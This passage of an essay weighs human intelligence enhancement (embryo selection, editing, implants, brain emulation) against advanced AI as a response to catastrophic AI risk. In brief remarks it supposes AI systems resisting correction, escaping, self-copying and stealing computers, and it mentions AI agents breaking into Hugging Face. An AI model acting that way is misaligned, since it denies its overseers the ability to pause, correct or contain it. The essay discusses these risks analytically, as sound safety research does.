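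Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on AI alignment before turning to human enhancement, adds that researchers trying to enhance adults would have little data. Geneticists can compare millions of people to learn which variants matter, but no such comparison exists for a new way of altering adult brains. Each volunteer might provide one result after a year or more, and IQ scores also rise simply because people have taken the test before. Animal tests could show whether the treatment was safe, but not whether it made people better at physics. Benson-Tilsen would join a very large, well-funded project on adults if there were one, but without it he expects progress to take decades.

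Brain implants have made more visible progress, but in restoring abilities lost to illness or injury. Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person better at reasoning. Since 2024, people with paralysis have used Neuralink implants to move a computer cursor by thinking about it. Other research teams have turned brain signals into words for people who could no longer speak, with up to 97 per cent accuracy in one patient.

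It isn't clear how a brain implant would raise intelligence. Neuralink's first device recorded from about 1,000 electrodes, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and reading a person's intention to move is much simpler than improving a chain of thought. An implant could connect a healthy person to an AI system, but this would mainly save them the time it takes to type. In the terms used earlier, it would improve their techne more than their intelligence.

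### Whether enhancement could arrive in time

The table compares the gains with the delays. It assumes that people start work at 20, which is early for a scientist.

| Method | Possible gain in IQ points | Evidence in people | When enhanced people could start work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulant drugs | 1.5 to 3 | Trials in healthy adults | Now |
| Best of 5 to 10 embryos | 3 to 7 | Sibling comparisons; no adult results | Late 2040s |
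| Best of 100 to 1,000 embryos | 12 to 15 | No normal embryos from lab-grown eggs | 20 years after the method works |
| Five rounds of selection | Up to 36 | None | 20 years after the method works |
| At least 100 edits to an embryo | Up to 15 for each 100 | Single-gene edits only | About 2075, if the 30-year estimate is right |
| Editing adult brains | Unknown | None for intelligence | Unknown |
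| Brain implants | Unknown | Restored movement and speech | Unknown |

The main objection to enhancement as a response to AI risk is that AI will arrive first. Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but he doubts anyone should be confident that it will. He argues that today's systems got most of their abilities by absorbing what people had already worked out, and that they are much worse than people at learning from a few examples and forming new concepts. GPT-6 Astra's success in research-level mathematics is some evidence against this argument, though its weaker results on unfamiliar puzzles support it.

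His stronger argument doesn't require AGI to be far away. Suppose each year brings a 5 per cent chance of AGI, that AGI would be fatal, and that enhanced people would eventually make the world safe. If extra investment meant they did so in 40 years rather than 50, it would prevent the catastrophe in cases where AGI would otherwise have arrived in the intervening decade. The chance of that is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI each year, it is about 1 per cent, a reduction in risk he still considers very valuable.

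The arithmetic is right, but it also shows how strong the objection is. If the chance of AGI arriving is 5 per cent a year, there is an 87 per cent chance that it arrives before year 40, so enhancement would probably come too late to help. The next table gives the chance that nobody has built AGI by the time enhanced people start work.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Work starts in 20 years | In 30 years | In 50 years |
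|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 36% | 21% | 8% |
| 2% | 67% | 55% | 36% |

Children whose parents choose among IVF embryos today would gain a few IQ points and take about twenty years to grow up. A much stronger method would take about thirty years to produce adults, if researchers developed it within ten. Benson-Tilsen thinks that $200 million to $1 billion might achieve this in five to ten years, somewhere with permissive rules, by combining lab-grown eggs with repeated editing or selection. That is optimistic, because nobody has yet made a normal human embryo from a lab-grown egg.

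One critic guesses that gains of 20 or 30 IQ points would take fifty years. This allows for caution, because researchers would want to see a generation of slightly modified children grow up healthy before making larger changes. Parents might also be slow to accept the technique. Benson-Tilsen would skip most of that wait, arguing that billions of living people already carry the variants and their lives show what the variants do. This argument is fair for a modest change, but weaker for an embryo with hundreds of favourable variants, a combination no living person has.

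A capability limit on AI is meant to lower the yearly chance of AGI, which changes the calculation. Benson-Tilsen asks what a pause is for if nobody uses it to find a lasting solution, and notes that finding a solution a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. He also thinks a credible plan for making people more capable would weaken one motive for building AGI, though he doesn't expect a large effect.

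But if the limit began in 2030 and researchers had a strong method ready by 2040, it would have to last until 2060 for the first enhanced children to reach 20. In the earlier example, a treaty between two superpowers had only about a 30 per cent chance of lasting that long. The historical record supports a limit of ten or twenty years, which would be long enough for children selected with today's scores to grow up, but probably too short for any of the stronger genetic methods. A limit could allow narrow AI tools, which might shorten the research, but the children would still take 20 years to grow up.

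## Comparing an enhanced person with an advanced AI

An enhanced person would have all three properties that Aguirre considers dangerous in combination. People already act on their own initiative and can think about almost any problem, and an enhanced person would also be more intelligent than nearly everyone around them. People also have goals that nobody chose for them, can lie about those goals, and resist attempts to change them. A society that forbids machines with these properties has to explain why it would let parents or doctors produce the same properties in a child.

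The table compares a general, autonomous AI that is more capable than people with a person whose IQ is 30 to 50 points higher than it would otherwise have been. No existing method can produce such a gain.

| Property | Advanced AI | Enhanced person |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of motives | Training, with results that developers can't yet verify | A human brain and a human upbringing |
| Intelligibility to others | Engineers can record everything inside it but interpret little | Private thoughts but familiar emotions |
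| Speed of thought | Possibly hundreds of times a person's | Much the same as other people's |
| Copying | Quick, if there are enough chips | Impossible; even a clone would be a different person |
| Self-modification | Could rewrite itself or train a successor within months | Learning and drugs; larger changes only in the next generation |
| Capability gap | No known upper limit | At most about 3 SDs above the ablest people alive |
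| Time to notice and correct errors | Perhaps only days | Decades, but nobody can undo the enhancement |
| Lawful power to stop it | Its owner can pause, retrain or delete it | The state can usually detain a person only for a crime |

The person is clearly less dangerous in speed, copying and self-modification. Enhanced biologists could help make the next generation even more intelligent, but each round of improvement would take at least 20 years, while AI companies release new models every few months. The other rows are harder to judge.

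### Whether enhanced people come "pre-aligned"

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that people come "pre-aligned" in a way that AI does not. According to If Anyone Builds It, enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and the smartest people alive already share the basic prosocial motives of the rest. For example, a girl whose parents chose her as an embryo has a brain that grew in the same way as her sister's. She loves her parents and feels guilty when she hurts someone, without an engineer having designed those feelings. An AI trained to talk like a person may produce the same words as she does for quite different reasons.

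Yudkowsky and Soares also propose enhancing people to a level short of superintelligence. Their researchers would need to be one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, so they would not have to stay sane while their minds grew a millionfold. That might be enough to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think people at that level might catch themselves rationalising, and might stop expecting a clever idea to work when it won't.

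The argument about motives is strongest for embryo selection. Every variant in the chosen embryo comes from one of its parents, so the couple could have had the same child by luck. The argument is weaker for an embryo with hundreds of edits, because nobody with that combination of variants has ever lived. Even for ordinary embryos, it shows only that the child's motives will be familiar. Alignment requires goals that the people affected could accept, and swindlers and warlords lack such goals even though they have the same brain architecture as everyone else.

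Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this. They say that any group can contain people who pursue their own interests at its expense, that this matters far more in a group trying to create a superintelligence, and that it is entirely reasonable to worry about a power grab. They expect these problems to be tractable if the people being enhanced start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly, and work in a well-designed institution.

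These conditions suit adults better than embryos. An institution could look at how a forty-year-old volunteer has treated other people, but nobody can see altruism in an embryo, and a child enhanced before birth has not agreed to join any institution. Her enhancement also happens all at once, so it can be gradual only across generations. Yet the methods most likely to produce large gains work on embryos. *HIA and X-risk part 2* adds that restricting enhancement to people of good character would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught, and assumes that it would be open to everyone. An institution could still choose carefully among enhanced people as adults, but it would have no control over those it turned down.

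### Value drift and upbringing

Value drift is a change in an agent's goals as it grows, learns or is modified. It happens to people without enhancement, when they have children, lose their faith or become rich. Enhancement could add other causes. Selecting for a high polygenic score for intelligence might lower a trait such as kindness if some of the same variants affect both, and parents would not know, because no good genetic score for kindness exists. Experience could also change an enhanced child's values. A girl who has won every argument with an adult since she was ten may conclude that other people's objections are usually wrong, and still believe this when one is right.

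*HIA and X-risk part 2* supports enhancement overall but collects the best reasons to fear it. One is that society would not know how to deal with people that intelligent. Parents and teachers might be worse at passing on their ethics to enhanced children, sympathising with them, finding them friends of similar ability, or noticing when they were lying or overconfident. The authorities might struggle to understand what enhanced adults were doing or to punish them for it. Enhanced people might also judge society harshly for falling short of their standards and recklessly decide to shake it up.

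How far enhanced people would fall outside the range we have experience with depends on where they start. With a gain of 50 IQ points, a child who would have scored 100 would score 150, and schools have taught many such children. A child who would have scored 140 would score 190. On a bell curve, only about one person in a billion scores that high, so no teacher or court has useful experience of such people. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan calls for people of this kind. The other proposed use of enhancement, moderate gains for a large number of children, would mostly produce people within the range we already know.

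The essay also suggests that the first parents to use such a controversial technology may be more overconfident than other parents, more hostile to rules and readier to enlist their children in a cause. The enhanced children might grow up antisocial or nihilistic if other people persecuted them. If they instead formed a close community, they might share the same mistakes and stop correcting each other. These are guesses about people who do not exist, and the essay presents many of its arguments as ones its writer doesn't believe. Some of the risks could shrink as enhancement became common, because later children would have more peers and less reason to feel persecuted.

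The most general objection is that enhancement aimed at IQ would make people more capable without making them wiser. *HIA and X-risk part 2* compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect greater intelligence to bring better judgement, so the dispute is about how closely intelligence and judgement are linked. A reader of the essay offered some evidence that the link is weak. By the reader's revised estimates, six or seven million people have IQs above 145, and almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI.

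That evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI risk and half of them have IQs above 145. Those 500 would be only about one in 12,000 of the people with IQs that high, but the other 500 would be about one in 16 million of everyone else. People with IQs above 145 would then be more than a thousand times as likely to do this work. The reader's figures are compatible with a strong link between intelligence and strategic judgement, or with no link.

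### Ordinary values and great power

Another objection is that enhanced people would be dangerous precisely because they would have normal human values. Stalin and Mao caused millions of deaths without any enhancement. Human decency developed among rough equals, who could retaliate against a cheat, warn others about him or vote him out, and it may not survive without these checks. On this view, anyone who fears a machine far more intelligent than people should also fear an equally intelligent person with an ordinary desire for status.

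History supports the claim about power, but power is not the same as intelligence. Stalin depended on police and officials to obey him, and an enhanced tyrant would also need people who could refuse. An AI that can copy itself needs much less cooperation, because the copies can do the work. An enhanced person with an obedient AI workforce would also depend less on other people. Limiting AI is therefore part of the answer to this objection, and it matters whether the AI tools the limit allows will refuse to help one person seize power.

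### Evidence on intelligence and conduct

Nobody can study people with an IQ of 190, but psychologists and economists have studied how intelligence within the ordinary range relates to conduct. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019) reports a series of experiments with 792 students at the University of Warwick. In the main experiment, students took a test of abstract reasoning and came back two days later to play a game for money. The economists had split them into higher- and lower-scoring groups without telling them why.

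The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, each earned 48 points. If both defected, each earned 25. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 50, and the cooperator earned 12. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance that the same pair would play another, so they could expect three more rounds on average. A player who betrayed a cooperative partner therefore gained 2 points immediately but would lose 23 in every later round if the partner retaliated by defecting from then on.

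The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40 per cent in the low-scoring ones. High scorers were better at sticking to a profitable strategy, while low scorers more often broke off successful cooperation to gain 2 points. High scorers were no more likely to say they cooperated because it was right or made them feel nice. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session.

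These results suggest that intelligence helps people see when cooperation benefits them and sustain it. That is good news for a society in which enhanced people need others and others can punish them, but it gives no reason to expect kindness towards people who cannot retaliate. The experiment also tested kindness more directly by grouping other students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism. The more agreeable students at first cooperated about 10 percentage points more often, but most of the difference disappeared with experience.

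When Proto and colleagues mixed high and low scorers, cooperation rose over time and both groups ended with similar earnings, so the more intelligent players do not seem to have exploited the others. But the players did not know each other's scores. Enhanced people might know or guess that they were dealing with someone less able.

Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested what happens when players do know about each other's intelligence. They showed some of their 430 subjects, at laboratories in Heidelberg and Frankfurt, their own test score and roughly what their partner had scored. In the prisoner's dilemma, knowing the scores cut the odds that the higher scorer would open by cooperating by almost 80 per cent, or about 12 percentage points. The effect grew with the gap in scores. Lambrecht and colleagues conclude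 that the more intelligent players trusted their partners less, perhaps because they expected them to make mistakes.

In another game, each pair had two good outcomes, one giving 48 points to one player and 25 to the other, and the other reversing the shares. Knowing the scores made the higher scorer about 6 percentage points more likely to insist on the better share. The lower scorers got their preferred outcome less often, but the higher scorers did no better because disagreements became more frequent. When the worse share was only 12 points, the higher scorers gave way instead. So a known difference in ability can damage cooperation even among university students, though how much depends on the points on offer.

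The other body of evidence concerns whether intelligent people are more manipulative or callous. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples totalling 10,313 people. The "dark triad" is Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism and psychopathy. The average correlations between these traits and intelligence ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.05 would explain only a quarter of one per cent of the variation between people. O'Boyle and colleagues found no support for the idea of the evil genius, or for the opposite idea that people manipulate others to make up for low intelligence.

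Later work supports the same conclusion. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) drew on 143 studies, and Clearer Thinking reports that its correlations between intelligence and dark triad traits ranged from −0.06 to 0.08. In Clearer Thinking's own sample of 701 people, those with higher IQs tended to be somewhat less narcissistic and sadistic, with correlations of −0.20 and −0.24.

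Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, put the correlation between general mental ability and agreeableness at −0.01, based on studies of nearly 330,000 people. For compassion, one part of agreeableness, they give 0.26. But the correlation between compassion and fluid ability, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, was −0.07. The 0.26 figure is therefore a poor basis for expecting enhanced people to be compassionate.

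If the correlations O'Boyle and colleagues found were linear, a gain of 50 IQ points would change callousness or manipulativeness by at most 0.17 SD, a very small change. But nobody knows whether the relationship stays linear at very high IQs. In a random sample of 10,313 people, about 14 would score above 145 and probably none above 160. The samples came almost entirely from the United States and Canada, and left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, who might include the most dangerous people. The subjects also described their own characters, and intelligent manipulators may be good at recognising questions that could incriminate them.

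The experiments on cooperation have similar limits. The students earned only about £20 each at Warwick and €12 in Germany. They could not change the rules of the game or harm the other players outside it. Neither kind of study followed anyone with great power over others. Both kinds compare people who differ naturally in intelligence, and an enhancement might affect character in ways that natural differences do not.

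Within the normal range, then, intelligence doesn't seem to make people morally much better or worse. That counts against the fear that enhancement would make people evil. But a callous person with 50 more IQ points would be about as callous as before and would have more ways to do harm.

### Numbers, time and the power to stop

All copies of an AI system would share any flaw in its character. Suppose each enhanced person and each new AI system has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. Among 1,000 enhanced people, about ten would be dangerous, and the other 990 could oppose them. If a company ran 1,000 copies of one AI system, there would be a 99 per cent chance that none was dangerous and a 1 per cent chance that all were, leaving no safe copies to resist them. Enhanced people would lose some of this protection if they grew up in one close community or if their parents all selected embryos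 for the same traits, but no two would be as alike as two copies of a program.

The capability gap is also smaller for enhanced people than for advanced AI, though its importance is hard to judge. An average person who gained 50 IQ points would only match people already alive. Another reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that humans are barely past the minimum intelligence needed for technology, so another 20 or 30 points on average might make a significant difference to the problems they can solve. The reader offers this as a reason for hope about alignment, but if the argument is right, it is also a reason for caution, because a small gain in IQ could greatly increase ability.

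An enhanced person develops slowly enough for others to notice problems, but those problems can be harder to correct than an AI's. A child takes two decades to become an adult, and parents, teachers and doctors can watch her the whole time. But if 10,000 enhanced children were born each year, about 200,000 would be alive by the time the eldest turned 20. Doctors who then discovered a serious flaw could stop enhancing embryos but could do little about the children already born. A company that finds a flaw in an AI system can pause every copy and retrain the model, as long as the system has not escaped or become able to resist.

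The law widens this difference, because a society can apply only some of Aguirre's five tests of control to an adult. It can set legal boundaries, overrule her decisions if she holds office, and try to persuade her, but it may not rewrite her goals or switch her off. A court could imprison an enhanced person for fraud, but not for being intelligent enough to commit fraud undetected. A society can therefore act against dangerous enhancement only before it happens, whereas it can also act against a machine after it is built.

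Like everyone else, an enhanced person is not corrigible. People tolerate this in each other because a person thinks slowly, cannot copy themselves, needs other people and eventually dies.

### Brain emulations

A whole brain emulation would be a software copy of a particular person's brain. Laboratories would scan the brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce how its cells affect one another. If this worked, the emulation would start with that person's memories and values, and so with human motives and emotions, but its owner could then copy it, speed it up and edit it. Nobody is close to emulating a human brain.

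Copying would create a workforce immediately. The copies would start out with the original's virtues and faults, so the owner would lose the protection that comes from variety. But this uniformity could be an advantage if the owner had scanned someone with an excellent character.

Speed could make those values less stable. An emulation running at 100 times normal speed would live through a century in one year, and nobody knows what a human mind is like after several centuries. Problems that take decades to develop in a person could appear in months, leaving much less time for anyone to notice them.

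Editing could remove an emulation's human motives altogether. An owner could make a hundred copies, change each one slightly, keep the most productive and delete the rest. After many rounds, the survivors might care only about work, even if nobody intended that change. The emulation could also run these experiments on copies of itself, which would allow the self-improvement that advocates of a limit fear in AI.

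In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon proposes that emulations might help to build safe AI but says they are not a stable resting point. This fits the reasoning above, since a society that began with trustworthy emulations would still need to stop owners from turning their emulations into something else, and stop the emulations from doing the same to themselves.

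In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that much depends on the order of discoveries. They thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. That argument has weakened since 2014, as companies have built huge data centres for AI that might also run emulations. Nobody knows how much computation an emulation would need. If one needed 10¹⁸ operations a second to run at normal speed, Aguirre's cap on running computation would allow one machine to run 100 emulations at that speed, or one emulation 100 times faster.

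Computer security matters just as much. Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulations to destabilise international politics if thieves can easily take over other people's processors. An emulation that wanted more copies of itself could steal the computers to run them, as an escaped AI might. Emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could keep their machines secure, and publishing the technology openly would then make it safer still. Without that security, openness might make emulation more dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are a reason to doubt that most computers are secure enough.

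Research on emulation could also help people build ordinary AI. The Effective Altruism Forum post *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that others could use the research's findings about the brain's algorithms, or an emulation of part of a brain, in a dangerous AI. It acknowledges that partial emulations may be harder to exploit than this suggests. In a discussion reported in Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that the research might not help AI much, because engineers can copy a brain without understanding how it works.

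They are right about a perfect copying process, but researchers on a real project would have to find out why their early emulations failed, which would probably teach them something about how brains think. Eckersley and Sandberg also think it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, although they hold this view less firmly.

Whether anyone could lawfully stop an emulation depends on its moral status. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, calls the status of animal emulations uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. If human emulations had the rights of the people they came from, deleting one might count as killing. Saving and pausing it would do less harm because it could resume later, so a court might order a pause where it could not order a deletion. If emulations had no rights, their owners could delete them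 at will, and the emulations would have a strong reason to escape.

### Brains coupled to computers

Connecting a living brain to a computer raises some of the same problems in a milder form, because the person remains one individual whom nobody can copy. Today's implants do little for healthy people. A future implant might let someone consult an AI as easily as they remember a name, with the AI doing much of the thinking. The person's motives would still be human, but the AI would have the same uncertainties as any other.

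How much the pair could speed up depends on how much of the thinking stays in the brain. If the brain has to do a tenth of the work at its normal speed, the pair can't be more than ten times as fast as the person alone, however fast the computer is. To be up to 100 times as fast, they would have to cut the brain's share to 1 per cent. Coupled minds therefore gain speed by giving less of the work to the brain, which is the part that comes "pre-aligned". At the extreme, the person approves decisions that she has no time to understand, like an employee who spends one second reviewing each action of an AI agent.

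The table shows which AI hazards return in each case.

| Hazard | Close coupling to a computer | Brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar motives | In the machine's share of the thinking | Few at first; more after editing |
| Great speed | As the brain's share of the work falls | Limited only by the hardware |
| Copying | The software but not the person | The whole mind |
| Self-modification | Software updates | Almost anything |
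| Too little time to correct errors | If the person approves without checking | At high speed |
| No clear right to stop it | If disconnection would injure the person | If emulations have human rights |

Coupling also creates a danger that an ordinary AI assistant does not. If an implant can influence mood or attention as well as supply information, a company or a hacker could change what a person wants by changing the implant's software. She might not notice, because the new desires would feel like her own. An implant that only sends and receives text is much safer, since she can disagree with its output and disconnect it. But someone who had relied on one since childhood might be unable to work without it, and a government that ordered her to switch it off would in effect disable part of her mind.

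## Estimating whether enhancement raises or lowers catastrophic risk

Even if enhanced people were no worse than anyone else, a society with many more very able people would make discoveries faster, including dangerous ones. In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* that this is a reason not to raise human intelligence unless people also become more moral. Benson-Tilsen has since set out reasons why enhancement might lower or raise the risk of an AI catastrophe.

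### Persson and Savulescu's argument

Persson and Savulescu start from the claim that people can do great harm much more easily than an equal amount of good. A life, a machine or a city depends on many parts working together, and breaking one of them may be enough to stop the whole. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they compare a person's life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards to stay up but falls when one is removed. People also have more opportunities to do great harm. Most drivers could kill several people on any day of the year but will never get the chance to save several, because that requires both a threat to other people's lives and the means to stop it.

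As science advances, it takes fewer people to do a given amount of harm. In the middle of the twentieth century, only a few states gained the power to destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect that in this century many more people, perhaps millions, will have such power, and a population of billions will always contain a few who want to use it. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and give them that power sooner. They conclude that until a moral improvement large enough to remove the danger becomes possible, scientific progress is "in one respect for the worse", and that cognitive enhancement adds to the problem.

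On this argument, enhancement raises the risk by giving more people the ability to cause a catastrophe, even if it makes no one less moral. Suppose each person with that ability has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing to use it. The chance that at least one of them would do so is 0.1 per cent if 1,000 people have the ability and 63 per cent if a million do.

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Persson and Savulescu put more weight on ordinary selfishness. Human moral instincts evolved in small groups, so people favour themselves and those close to them over strangers and future generations. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), they add that people might cause a catastrophe without wanting one, either as a side effect of pursuing wealth or power or by mistake, and that a mistake is more likely to damage a working system than to improve it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a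 similar prediction about technology in general.

### Replies from Harris and Fenton

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) rejects the claim that harming people is easier than helping them. In 2009, a passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight to Detroit probably saved all of the about 290 people on board within moments. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and this still saves lives every year. Persson and Savulescu reply that very few people are ever next to a bomber, and that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year programme that had to reach every country.

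Persson and Savulescu are right about what one person can do on an ordinary day. But a society's safety depends on everything its members do to prevent harm, and the claim about individuals doesn't show whether harm or prevention is stronger overall. Persson and Savulescu themselves note that pilots, doctors and chefs often hold hundreds of lives in their hands, and that laws and security measures discourage them from misusing this power.

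Harris also objects that wickedness may not be the main danger, citing the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a single incompetent person could cause a disaster. Making people kinder would do little about incompetence, while making them more intelligent might do a lot. Persson and Savulescu had always accepted that incompetence is dangerous, and by 2024 they conceded that cognitive enhancement may also be necessary, so that people can better predict the consequences of their actions. If enhancement gives malicious people more power but makes everyone else less accident-prone, its overall effect depends on whether malice or error is the bigger threat.

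In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Fenton argues that Persson and Savulescu undervalue the benefits of science. They had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. Fenton replies that the gain is small only for people who already live well, and that a family facing disease or crop failure could gain a great deal. She adds that refusing to enhance people could also threaten humanity's survival, for example if more able scientists and economists were needed to solve climate change in time.

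Persson and Savulescu replied that even a very slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. That is reasonable, but it favours neither side if catastrophe is possible both with and without enhancement.

Fenton's other objection is that moral enhancement by drugs or genetic methods would require great scientific advances. If society slowed science until people were more moral, it would also delay the means of making them more moral. Gordon and Ragonese develop this point in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. *The current debate* judges Persson and Savulescu's defence against Fenton largely successful, but finds that it leaves this objection unanswered.

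In their reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu deny that they want to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They ask why society can't pursue cognitive and moral enhancement at once and direct some of the faster science towards the moral kind. This makes their position more plausible, but it turns a case against raising intelligence into advice about research priorities. Harris and Fenton had some reason to read the 2008 article as making a stronger claim, because it said that the growth of knowledge will be "instrumentally bad for us on the whole" (quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*).

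### The reversal test

Fenton points out that Persson and Savulescu's argument treats intelligence as having a best level, above which more intelligence harms people. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) offer a way to challenge such claims and correct for status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the present state of things because it is familiar. Under their test, someone who thinks that both raising and lowering a quantity would be bad is claiming that its present value is the best one available, and needs to give a reason.

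The *reversal test* puts the burden of proof on people who oppose both raising and lowering human intelligence. According to a passage quoted in LessWrong's entry on the test, a quantity that can take many values has only a few local optima (values better than those on either side), so it would be surprising if the present value were one. A council that opposes both raising and lowering a speed limit of 30 may have a good reason, because engineers chose that figure for the road, whereas nobody chose the average level of human intelligence to keep civilisation safe from its own technology.

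Benson-Tilsen applies the test to AI risk in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He thinks making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and that the present level of intelligence is very unlikely to be the best one. He concludes that more intelligence would probably reduce the risk, though he does not claim this is a real proof.

One reply is that less intelligence might well reduce the risk for a while. Without able physicists there would be no nuclear weapons, and without able programmers nobody would be close to building AGI. If average intelligence fell by 15 points, AI research might almost stop. But less competent people would then control the weapons that already exist, and they would be less likely to find a lasting solution. The total risk over several centuries could therefore be higher, even if the risk in each year were lower.

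Many advocates of an AI limit easily pass the same test for machines, because they would gladly make AI less capable than it is now.

The better reply is that society has adapted to the present level of intelligence. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that whatever ability society has to regulate dangerous technology depends on conditions staying roughly as they are. Courts, schools and tax offices developed by trial and error around people about as clever as today's. If so, the present level really is a local optimum, because these institutions suit it better than a higher or lower one.

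This argument meets the test, but it mainly counts against rapid change, because institutions can adjust to gradual change. Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade in many rich countries during much of the twentieth century, or 15 points in 50 years, and their institutions coped. The comparison is imperfect, because psychologists disagree about how much of the rise reflected intelligence rather than skill at taking tests. Strong enhancement could also produce the same gain in a single generation and concentrate it in a few families.

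Bostrom and Ord have a second thought experiment for people who think change would do too much harm. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence slightly, and people use a permanent enhancement to cancel the effect. Many years later, the poison starts to disappear, so people will gradually become more intelligent than before unless they act to prevent it. Few people would want to prevent it, which suggests that they do not think the present level is best. But because the rise is gradual, the example doesn't address the fear that institutions could not keep up with a rapid one.

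Bostrom and Ord conclude that the consequentialist case for cognitive enhancement is very strong. Clarke (2016) argues that their reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they think. In the debate about catastrophic risk, the test requires opponents of enhancement to give an argument, and the adaptation argument is a serious one.

### The arithmetic of rare talent

A small rise in average intelligence would make the rarest abilities much more common, because a bell curve falls steeply at its edges. About one person in 32,000 has an IQ above 160. If the average rose by 5 points and the spread stayed the same, about one in 8,100 would, or four times as many. If it rose by 15 points, about one in 740 would, or 43 times as many. The table shows how this multiple grows for rarer abilities.

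| Score | People with this score now | Multiple if the average rises 5 points | Multiple if it rises 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 130 | 1 in 44 | 2.1 | 7 |
| Above 145 | 1 in 740 | 2.8 | 17 |
| Above 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 3.9 | 43 |
| Above 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 5.3 | 110 |

Large gains for a few people can matter more than small gains for everyone. If a tenth of children gained 15 IQ points, the average would rise by only 1.5 points, but people above 160 would be five times as common, a larger increase than if every child gained 5 points. If 1 per cent of children gained 5 points, roughly what embryo selection might achieve today, the number above 160 would rise by about 3 per cent. Today's methods are therefore too weak to have much effect on catastrophic risk in either direction.

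These figures are based on the assumptions that the bell curve holds at very high scores, where the tests are least reliable, and that a person who reaches 160 through enhancement is as able as one who reaches it without it.

### More ideas, more abundance and wiser researchers

Benson-Tilsen agrees with Persson and Savulescu that harming is easier than helping, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Since good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones, extra intelligence should be more useful for achieving them. He expects it to help most with tasks that allow only one attempt, such as building the first superintelligence. Developers who just want a more powerful AI can learn from each failure that doesn't kill them, while those who want a safe superintelligence have to work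 out beforehand what could go wrong.

The two conclusions apply to different harms. When many people can already cause a harm, extra intelligence adds little to the danger and may greatly improve defences against it, as Benson-Tilsen expects. When a harm is just beyond what today's experts can do, extra intelligence could make it possible, as Persson and Savulescu fear. Building a superintelligence is still beyond today's experts, so even people who want to build one without caring about safety need new ideas.

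Benson-Tilsen also argues that abundance would weaken the motive for building AGI. People want AGI largely because they expect it to cure diseases and make them richer. If millions of human geniuses were already doing this, people would have less reason to risk building AGI, and AI companies would find it harder to convince the public that the risk was justified. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI developers and negotiating treaties.

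His evidence is the improvement in health, peace and liberty over several centuries, which he thinks may have come from growing wealth. But people also invented nuclear weapons during those centuries, and companies in the United States, one of the world's richest countries, are leading the race to AGI, so wealth has not yet removed the motive. Enough wealth might remove it, but would also let people buy more chips to build AGI.

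Benson-Tilsen also expects more intelligent AI researchers to be wiser about the danger. Someone who understands exponential growth will be afraid of a pandemic when there are only a thousand cases, and he thinks a sufficiently able researcher would likewise see the danger of superintelligence early. Researchers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings if most of the people giving them were clearly more able than they were and knew more about AI.

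He admits that even very intelligent people can talk themselves into believing what suits them. Understanding the danger also may not be enough. Dario Amodei has warned about the risks at length, yet he thinks a halt is infeasible and Anthropic still builds frontier models. When competition pushes a company to keep building, a more intelligent chief executive could make the same decision.

Benson-Tilsen's argument about access avoids some of these difficulties. Societies usually rely on a large majority to restrain the few people who break the rules. An enhancement available only to a minority could help them escape this restraint, but one available to everyone would also make the majority better at enforcing the rules. However, access would have to be wide in practice, and few families could afford a method that costs millions of dollars per child.

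### Visible projects and theoretical research

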